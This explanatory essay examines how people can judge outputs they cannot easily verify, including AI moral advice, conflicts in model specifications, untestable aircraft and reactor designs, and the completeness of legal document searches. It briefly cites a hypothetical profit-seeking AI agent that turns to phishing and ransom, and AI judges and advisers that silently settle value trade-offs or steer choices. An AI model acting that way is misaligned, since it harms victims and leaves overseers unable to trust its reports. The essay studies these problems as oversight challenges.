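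Early accounts can make the worse plan look better. Suppose two agents start with $500 each. One spends $300 on stock that will eventually sell for $600, and the other does nothing. The buyer has only $200 in cash after the purchase but ends with $800, while the other agent still has $500. Counting unsold stock at its purchase price would make them equal just after the purchase, but then an agent could fill a warehouse with goods nobody wants and look no worse. In *AutoVend*, warehouse stock can't be sold until someone puts it in a machine.

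Waiting for the final profit avoids these errors, but profit doesn't show how the agent earned it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers it can do so by sending phishing emails and demanding ransoms. Its accounts would look excellent, so to catch the problem the owner would also have to judge the steps it took.

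## Advice on trade-offs between values

Suppose a health service can afford only one of two policies. Policy A saves 100 people who will each live another 10 years. Policy B saves 40 people who will each live another 60 years. An AI adviser recommends B, and all its figures are right. Whether B is the better policy still depends on what the health service should count:

| What counts | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
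|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 100 | 40 | A |
| Years of life | 1,000 | 2,400 | B |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% a year | 853 | 1,107 | B |
| Years of life, discounted at 5% a year | 772 | 757 | A |

Discounting gives later benefits less weight. At a 5% discount rate, a year of life t years from now counts as 1/1.05<sup>t</sup> of a year. Raising the rate from 3% to 5% reverses the recommendation, but an adviser could present the rate as a technical setting.

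People could know exactly how long every patient lived and still disagree about whether a policy that saves more lives is better than one that saves more years of life. Waiting for the outcome can help someone judge a forecast or a long plan, but it would not settle this choice. To judge an AI's recommendation here, someone has to weigh lives against years, which is also the hard part of making it.

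An adviser can narrow the question. Suppose saving a person counts for c years plus the years they have left. Policy A, which saves 100 people with 10 years left, scores 100(c + 10), and policy B, which saves 40 people with 60 years left, scores 40(c + 60). A scores higher if c is above about 23.3, and B scores higher if c is below it. The judge only has to decide which side of that threshold c is on, but that can't be measured.

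### Why good moral advisers are hard to recognise

People who need moral advice can't tell which advisers are good, a difficulty philosophers call the credentials problem. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, compares moral experts with quantum physicists, who can check each other's claims while a layperson has to trust them. Someone who seeks moral advice is like the layperson, because they have decided that their own judgement is not good enough for the question.

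Laypeople can trust physics because anyone can see whether its predictions come true. Philosophers test moral theories too, by comparing them with judgements about particular cases. But Cholbi points out that people often consult a moral expert because they disagree about those judgements.

*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath, 2011) presents a related puzzle for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, deferring to a moral expert should be as normal as deferring to a doctor, but it seems suspicious. One explanation is that nobody can independently check how reliable a moral adviser is. A person who knows no meteorology can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but moral advice can only be compared with other moral opinions, whose reliability nobody has independently checked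 either.

The suspicion mostly concerns pure moral deference, which is accepting someone's answer to the moral question itself. Accepting a doctor's estimate of how long the patients will live is different, because the doctor has facts that the judge lacks. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation for the suspicion, which is that people who defer on a moral question usually defer to someone no better placed to answer it. An AI system might one day be better placed, but the judge would need a way to know that.

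Calibration is a problem for the judge as well. Sherman (2014) reads McGrath's arguments as implying that people should worry when many others reject their moral views, and he challenges that conclusion in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. If McGrath is right, a judge who rejects advice because it conflicts with her own opinion has little reason to think the mistake is the adviser's.

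Moral experts may still exist. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers have an obvious interest in that answer, and those surveyed disagreed about what the expertise consists of.

A judge could also ask how life went for people who took an adviser's earlier advice. This may work for private dilemmas, where the client's later relief or regret is informative. It works less well for policies A and B, because the people the chosen policy failed to save can't be asked.

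### What a judge can still check

Much moral advice contains factual claims that a judge can check, such as how many people each policy would save. A judge can also test whether the advice is consistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats giving the same advice on the same issue as an uncontroversial requirement. It found that ChatGPT's advice did not meet this requirement but influenced users anyway.

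*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two well-known dilemmas to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o's answers favoured pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and opposed it 30.7% of the time, so two people asking separately would get opposite advice about a quarter of the time. o1-mini's answers favoured pulling it 99.2% of the time. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five means pushing a man to his death. GPT-4o's answers opposed pushing him 89% of the time and never favoured it, while o1-mini's favoured it 40.1% of the time and opposed it 19.4%. A consistency check would rate o1-mini higher on the first dilemma and GPT-4o higher on the second, but it would not show whether either model's advice was right.

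Consistency is more useful when the judge applies it to their own values. On some views, good advice is whatever the judge would endorse after careful reflection. Cholbi describes a method for this, reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their principles with their judgements about cases and revise both until they fit. For example, a judge who uses the formula above and prefers policy A must set c above 23.3. That judge must then save two people who each have one year left rather than one person who has 25, since 2(c + 1) is greater than c + 25 whenever c is above 23. Many people would find that hard to accept, and would have to change the formula, the choice of policy A or their view of the new case.

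An adviser can find such test cases quickly, but the judge still has to think them through, and that reflection becomes most of the effort of judging. The adviser could also influence the result by choosing which cases to present.

Others think a fair procedure matters more than a correct verdict. A health service could let a citizens' panel set c, and a judge could then check whether the panel was representative and heard both sides. This is much easier than working out the right value of c, but it only tests whether the procedure was fair. Using a panel also avoids a weakness of systems that copy one expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on practice cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one particular ethicist would advise.

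Finally, a judge may recognise a good argument that they could not have found. Someone inclined towards policy A might change their mind on hearing that its patients have already lived the years that policy B's patients would lose. Critique assistance relies on this ability, but a judge may also find a bad argument persuasive.

### Advice that readers prefer

In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's to be more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. An early version of the paper, quoted in Scientific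 American, concluded that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

The study measured persuasion. A high correctness rating means that the advice seemed correct to readers, and the credentials problem is whether such readers can tell if advice is correct. The published paper's title is more carefully worded and refers only to "perceived moral expertise".

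An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them who had written each one. The participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those written by people. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to writing style and notes that the human answers came from university undergraduates. If the reply is right, training an AI on such ratings would mainly improve its style.

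### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades answers to dilemmas against a list of criteria, not by whether the verdict is right. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria. A criterion might require an answer to identify a particular consideration or explain how two considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each set of criteria.

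When two experts graded the same answers, they largely agreed on which criteria the answers met (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI models did well at avoiding harmful advice but met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations against one another.

The researchers also had experts write essays for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The researchers intended this, since they chose dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. But it means that strong essays for opposing policies should score about the same. *MoReBench* measures agreement with experts about what good reasoning contains, so a judge could use it to reject careless advice but not to choose between two careful recommendations.

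Even that agreement depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had GPT-5.4 look for criteria that were too specific, and rewrote 44% of those in the public half of the benchmark. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that models reason about ethics much better than the original scores suggested.

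Another possibility is that the new criteria are too easy. After the rewrite, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. GPT-5.4 had also proposed the changes, and another of the 13 models had reviewed them. Without an independent measure of good moral reasoning, it is hard to tell which set of criteria is better.

Zhu and Lazar's other main result is more useful to a judge. They asked 11 models to write their own criteria for 100 dilemmas and compared these with the philosophers' criteria. Points that only the models made outnumbered points that only the philosophers made by 5,748 to 2,542. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting concrete steps, but many others were about matters like deception or people's rights. Models can therefore help a judge notice neglected considerations, though the judge must still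 decide how much each one matters.

Researchers can also measure whether a model reaches the same verdicts as people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts and reasons on 500 moral questions and found that people and models gave systematically different reasons for their verdicts. This difference matters in new cases where the reasons favour different choices. For example, an adviser who counts lives saved and one who counts years of life saved would both rather save 100 people with 60 years left than 40 people with 10 years left. They would disagree if one policy saved more lives and the other saved more years.

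In *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish predicting what people would say from correctly applying a moral theory, and point out that a model can do either without the other. They find no shared set of right answers even for applying a theory, which should be easier to judge because the judge doesn't have to decide whether the theory is true. The conceptual arguments that METR used to test models also lack a shared set of right answers.

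### Debate about contested facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people judged claims correctly. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side, which was wrong about half the time.

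Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. After the discussion, judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

In the single-adviser sessions, advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but they also misled many judges. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

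These controversial claims were about matters of fact, so one debater in each session was defending something false. In a debate about policies A and B, both sides could rely entirely on true statements. Debate might correct mistakes about survival rates and narrow the dispute to the value of c, but the judge would still have to choose c without evidence. Researchers who repeated the experiment with such questions could measure how often judges changed their minds, but not how often the change was correct.

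### When an AI company's principles conflict

AI companies face the same difficulty when they write behavioural guidelines for their models. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that principles like "avoid harm" don't specify how to weigh them against other principles in borderline cases. The person or AI comparing two answers has to do that weighing.

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers gave three AI judges OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public guidelines for its models, and asked whether various answers complied. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and the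 kappa for all three, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the same principles differently.

Clearer wording of principles may not help much. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that when two AI models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. With principles from an improved method, they agreed 73.0% of the time.

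Outright contradictions explain only some of these problems. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec and had an AI look for pairs that no single answer could satisfy. The AI reported 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to reply with only the code. One rule requires leaving the rest of the user's text unchanged, and another requires working code. Confirming such a contradiction is fairly easy once someone has described the situation, so this part of judging guidelines does have a verification gap.

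More often, the guidelines don't cover the trade-off, and the judge settles it without mentioning that it has done so. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this silent value completion. They gave six AI judges a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, and told them to pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. All six got every clear case right. But when each answer was better on at least one criterion, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. Whenever a judge chose the same answer in both presentation orders, that answer was better on more criteria, although the instructions prohibited majority voting.

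Models that reason before answering made this mistake in only two of 9,720 judgements. They did less well when given ordinary text and no rule for trade-offs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did not state the assumption that decided its answer in 29.8% of 400 such conflicts. An adviser does the same thing if it recommends policy B without saying that it is counting years rather than lives. A judge can catch this without knowing whether lives or years matter more, by checking whether the stated reasons are enough to support the recommendation.

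Disagreement among AI judges can also show where guidelines are incomplete. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that runs models from different companies on real conversations, traces their disagreements to particular passages and drafts new wording for a person to approve. But *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) warns that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires a choice about values. If the health service wrote down that c is 20, every competent judge would choose policy B, by 3,200 to 3,000. Their agreement would show that they had followed the rule, but the health service would still need a reason for choosing 20 rather than 25, which would favour policy A.

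## First-of-a-kind designs that cannot be tested in advance

Someone has to decide whether a new kind of aircraft or reactor is safe before it carries passengers or starts up, when there are no early results to judge it by. Engineers can test parts and prototypes, but the failures that matter most may be too rare to show up in any affordable test.

### How long a failure-free test must run

A common requirement for critical aircraft equipment is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single type of critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

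Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is e<sup>−λt</sup>. To show with 99% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, the test must be so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 1% chance of passing:

e<sup>−λt</sup> = 0.01, so t = 4.6/λ = 4.6 billion hours,

or about 525,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to about 52 years, but Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that systems of this kind are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

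The test takes this long partly because a flight-control program handles at least ten inputs every second, and any of them could make it fail. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, its first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. If it handled one input a month, and each input took a tenth of a second to test, the average would be 16 days. So a system that makes a few important decisions may be testable, if someone can recreate the situations and tell whether each decision was right.

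### Fixing faults and adding backups

As engineers test a program and fix the faults they find, statistical models can use the times between failures to estimate how reliable it has become. But testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

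Butler and Finelli extrapolated the reliability trends of six experimental programs to the level a flight-control system requires. By that estimate, finding just the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could then establish the whole system's reliability by testing each version for a feasible time.

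The failures are usually not independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on one in 1,000 of the hard inputs but never on the others. Each version then fails on one input in a million. But any two versions fail together on one input in a billion, 1,000 times as often as independent failures would coincide.

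A feasible test may not reveal that two versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test still has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

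### What a track record or a proof adds

If testing can't provide enough confidence, most of it must come from what the judge already believes. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior belief counts as much as b hours of failure-free testing. After t₀ hours of real testing without a failure, the judge should give the system a 50% chance of running for another b + t₀ hours without one. If a regulator wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000, b has to be 999,000, which means the regulator must have been almost convinced before the test began.

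A successful track record is one source of prior belief. Suppose a company's design method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the judge started with no opinion about the method. The chance of success on the next project is then

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten successes the formula gives 92%, and it takes 998 successes to reach 99.9%. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. If "success" means one failure in a billion hours, it may be unclear whether the earlier projects succeeded.

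Engineers can gain confidence in a bridge by making it stronger than necessary, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Software has no such margin, because a program can give the right answer for an input of 40 and crash on 20.

A mathematical proof can cover every input without testing any of them. Checking a proof can take much less work than finding it, as with the proof of the shortest tour. But a proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If the description omits a way for a sensor to fail, the program can behave exactly as proved and still cause an accident.

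Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, suggest treating proofs and good engineering practice as evidence that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The judge may not need to be certain. If a judge is rightly 90% confident that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 10%, however long the fleet flies. A failure rate of one per billion hours allows the same risk over 30 years. But an imperfect program may fail often, so the airline must be able to ground the fleet after the first failure.

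The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993 prescribed good practice rather than a numerical limit on software errors, because no method of estimating such errors was trustworthy enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

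The alternative is to avoid needing such reliable software. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing with 99% confidence that software meets that rate takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible if the demands can be simulated realistically. A separate safety mechanism then has to supply the rest of the protection.

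### The yield of Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the popular explanation that the designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the isotopes in the fuel. If that explanation were true, reviewers who shared the designers' assumption would have made the same mistake. Knowledge of lithium-7 was poor. Between March and July 1954, the estimated probability that a fast neutron would produce tritium, a fusion fuel, from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold. But when researchers at Los Alamos repeated the yield calculation with modern programs, lithium-7 reactions contributed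 little. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other main US weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own programs.

Bates and Chadwick suspect another part of the original calculation, perhaps the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they say the true cause may never be fully understood. The explosion immediately showed that the prediction was wrong but not which assumption was to blame, and experts repeated the wrong explanation for decades.

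The history *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013) describes how the people responsible for safety, besides using the predicted yield, had asked the designers for the largest yield the bomb could possibly have. The designers' answer, sent 11 days before the test, allowed for a yield as high as the one that occurred. The task force based protection for people on the maximum yield and protection for equipment on the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had earlier told staff to plan for even more than 15 megatons, which may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself. Giving that instruction required him to recognise how uncertain the existing yield calculation was, but not to produce a better one.

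That margin allowed for a larger explosion but could not make up for a mistake about where the debris would fall, so it did not protect the people on nearby atolls from radioactive fallout. Months before the test, scientists had scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert, and their map showed the inhabited atolls far outside the dangerous area. The planners put little trust in this method, since Bravo was thousands of times more powerful and would explode over wet coral. But their own forecast did not adequately account for debris falling from the stratosphere. *CASTLE BRAVO* argues that fallout would have reached the atolls even at the predicted yield, because a later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of similar size.

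### What predicts trouble in a new plant

For chemical plants, simple facts about a design predict its problems surprisingly well. For the RAND Corporation study *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the US and Canada. Most of the plants used some technology that was new at commercial scale. They compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with the actual costs, after removing the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the actual cost, and the last ones, made when the engineering was complete, averaged 93%.

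For 43 plants, the researchers also compared production in months 7 to 12 with the capacity in the design. Companies usually assumed that a plant would reach at least 85%, but 22 of the 43 did not. The main results were:

| Feature of the plant or estimate | Effect on estimated cost as a share of actual cost (percentage points) | Effect on production as a share of design capacity (percentage points) |
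|---|---|---|
| Each 10% of estimated cost spent on unproven technology | −3.0 | – |
| Each level of missing detail about the site and engineering | −4.0 (−6.4 if the process is still in development) | – |
| Each process step in the plant | −1.1 | – |
| Each process step that is new | – | −9.7 |
| Each 10% of heat and material equations based on real plants | – | +3.3 |
| Plant mainly processes solids | – | −17.9 |

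Problems with impurities also predicted cost overruns, and problems with waste handling predicted low production. An otherwise average plant estimated at $100 million would cost about $112 million if it used no unproven technology, and about $134 million if unproven technology made up half the estimated cost.

The number of new steps mattered more for production than their share of the cost. This makes sense because one failed step, even a cheap one, can stop the whole plant. The nine plants without any new steps averaged 94% of their design capacity, and the others averaged 66%.

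These results suggest a large verification gap. Designing a plant takes years, but counting its new steps takes little time once a basic diagram exists. The full models explained 83% of the variation in cost accuracy and 90% of the variation in production, which correspond to judge validities of r = 0.91 and r = 0.95.

Those values are probably too high for new plants. The researchers chose the best predictors from a large set of data and then measured their accuracy on the same plants. Some predictors were engineers' ratings of how difficult development had been, and the engineers may have remembered more difficulties at plants that later performed badly. Merrow and colleagues warn against applying the exact figures to other plants.

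Even with lower validity, such a model could show an investor that a plant will probably cost more and produce less than promised, but not which step will fail. Designers could also easily manipulate it if they earned approval by describing new steps as proven ones.

### Preparing and reviewing a reactor design

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does examine individual parts of a design. The American company NuScale asked it to certify a small modular reactor, a type meant to be built largely in factories. According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, NuScale spent over $500 million and more than 2 million working hours on the information needed for its application. The application was over 12,000 pages long, and NuScale supplied another 2 million pages for the NRC's audits.

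NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* records that the application arrived in January 2017. The NRC finished its final safety evaluation in August 2020, more than three and a half years later. Some of the reviewing had begun before the application. Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators* includes a report that NuScale had already paid more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of NRC staff time. Those hours equal about 2% of the hours NuScale spent, but they exclude the main review. If 100 people had worked full time throughout the main review, they would have spent about 650,000 hours, roughly a third of NuScale's total.

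Judging the design probably took fewer hours than preparing the application, but only because NuScale had to produce the evidence. Many of NuScale's 2 million hours went into making the design possible to judge. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend planning for validation from the start. They argue that an accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if few parts need individual modelling and their failures interact in simple ways.

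A design is easier to judge when reviewers have already reviewed a similar one. Power Magazine's *NuScale's 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order* reports that the NRC approved a more powerful version of the reactor in less than two years and at a lower cost than expected. Reviewers could focus on what had changed. An AI system that proposed a completely new design each time would lose this advantage, even if every design were good.

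### New materials and new viruses

How hard an AI-made design is to judge depends on the available test. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory, had made dozens of new materials in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted the materials would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software compared X-ray patterns of the products with those expected from the predicted structures.

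A group of outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, then examined the evidence for 43 products and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. They had to reinterpret the X-ray data for each product and compare the results with known compounds, which took specialist knowledge missing from the automated analysis. They did not have to make the materials again.

One of the main problems was that the predictions assumed each element had its own positions in the crystal, while in real materials different elements often share positions at random. The chemists judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The software checked for the predicted ordered structures, so its test was not independent of the predictions.

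AI-designed viruses were much easier to judge. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested about 300 designs in the lab, and 16 produced working viruses, a success rate of about 5%. A working virus stops the bacteria from growing, so the team could tell whether a genome worked without understanding it. At that success rate, testing about 55 designs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

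The viruses were also first-of-a-kind designs, but the researchers needed just some of them to work, and each failure had only minor consequences. If they had needed to show that a virus would almost never evolve to infect another species, they would have faced the same problem as the aircraft engineers, because a few hundred successful tests are very weak evidence that failures are as rare as one in a billion.

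### When a simulator helps

Simulation removes much of the waiting. A million simulated aircraft, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 4.6 billion hours in under two days. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The limit is now often the realism of the simulated conditions and the reliability of the program that checks the outputs. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a condition that would make the aircraft fail, even an unlimited number of perfect runs would leave about a 1% chance that the aircraft has that flaw.

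Simulators are most reliable when backed by real measurements from conditions similar to those of the new design. For example, engineers size the equipment in a chemical plant with equations for the heat and material entering and leaving each step. Production was much lower at the plants where these equations came from theory instead of existing plants. With everything else equal, the RAND model predicts that production will be 33 percentage points lower at a plant where none of the equations came from existing plants than at one where all of them did. Merrow and colleagues suspect that one new step early in the process can also make the calculations for every later step uncertain.

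A simulator can also repeat the designer's error. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers often derive reliability models from the design. They may build in the assumption that the parts of a program run in the planned order, so the model can't show what happens when they don't. A-Lab's software had a similar weakness, since it was built on the assumption that the predicted structures were the right ones to look for.

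The danger is greater if an AI uses the simulator to choose its design. The earlier table on judge validity implies that if the simulator's validity is 0.7, the top-scoring design out of 1,000 will score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, but its true quality will average only 2.27 above. Running the same simulator again would give the same inflated score. A second simulator that is equally accurate but has independent errors would score the design about 1.59 above the mean on average, which would show that the first score was too high. If both simulators rely on the same wrong theory, the second score will be inflated too.

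A simulated failure is often more useful to a judge than a simulated success. It identifies conditions under which the design may fail, and engineers can sometimes recreate them with a single part or a small prototype. After a simulated success, the judge still has to consider everything the simulator might have left out.

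## Checking that a search or report has left nothing important out

A report that leaves out an important fact can look just like a complete one, as can a simulator that leaves out a dangerous condition. If a report gives a wrong date, a judge can look it up. An omission gives the judge no statement to check, so the judge can find it only by looking where the author did not, which is part of the author's own job.

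One counterexample refutes the claim that nothing is missing, but there is usually no quick way to confirm it. The same is true of the claim that a route is the shortest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, imagine a reviewer who can always tell whether a given item belongs on a list. This reviewer can find every wrong item on a ten-item list with ten judgments, one per item, but can't rule out a missing eleventh item without considering every possible candidate or knowing how many items there should be. Occasionally the number is known. Anyone who knows there are 50 US states can see that a list of 49 is incomplete, but they still have to work out which one is missing.

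The usual measure of completeness is recall, the share of all relevant items that a search found. Precision is the share of the found items that are relevant. Suppose 200 relevant documents exist, and a search returns 40 of them along with 10 irrelevant ones. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 20%. The searcher can calculate the precision by reading the 50 documents, but calculating the recall also requires knowing that the search missed 160 relevant ones.

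### The lawyers who expected 75%

In the late 1970s, San Francisco was suing the engineering contractors that had built its regional rail system, over cost overruns and missed deadlines. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) puts the lawsuit at $237 million. The defence kept just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM system that searched their full text for chosen words.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how much the defence could find. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each request. They read the results and asked for further searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied.

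The researchers then estimated recall for 40 of the requests. Relevant documents usually made up less than 2% of the collection, so a random sample of the whole collection would have contained very few. The researchers instead sampled documents that had narrowly failed to match, such as those containing three of the four search terms. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own results.

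Average recall was 20%, and only one of the 40 searches reached 75%. The 20% is an upper limit, because the researchers didn't count relevant documents elsewhere in the collection. But average precision was 79%, so most of what the lawyers read was useful. For every 100 documents they received, about 76 were relevant, and the searches missed at least 300 other relevant ones. Blair attributes the lawyers' confidence to what the researcher Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance": finding a lot on a subject creates the impression that little remains hidden.

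The lawyers were good at judging individual documents. When the researchers sent them the same documents again during the six-month test, the lawyers never changed a verdict between relevant and irrelevant. But they couldn't predict the words other people had used. People who were perhaps to blame for an accident wrote about an "unfortunate situation". Documents about a system called "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent over 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

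Earlier tests of full-text search had gone well, but they used collections of fewer than 760 documents. In a large collection, a single word can return over 10,000 documents, so searchers add words to narrow the results, and each added word excludes some relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. A search that requires five such words has a 0.7<sup>10</sup> chance, or less than 3%, of finding a given relevant document. The computer scientist Gerard Salton considered the STAIRS results typical of the text-search systems then in use (Salton, 1986).

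The study took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars. A careless check would have been cheaper and made the search look better, since an evaluator who barely looks for missed documents will find few and report high recall. IBM said its internal studies had found recall of 80–90%. The city had settled the lawsuit shortly before the evaluation, partly because the defence had convinced it that the defence had better control of the documents.

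### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers now have a much cheaper check, called an elusion test. Sidley, a law firm, describes it as reviewing a random sample of the "null set", which contains the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers rejected. The estimate is

missed documents = (relevant documents in the sample ÷ sample size) × size of the discarded pile.

Suppose a search found 1,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. If a judge reads a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents, or 1.5% of them, and finds 15 relevant ones, then about 1% of the discarded documents are relevant. The search therefore missed about 1,000 relevant documents, and its recall is about 50%. Allowing for sampling error, it could have missed between about 560 and 1,640, which puts recall between 38% and 64%.

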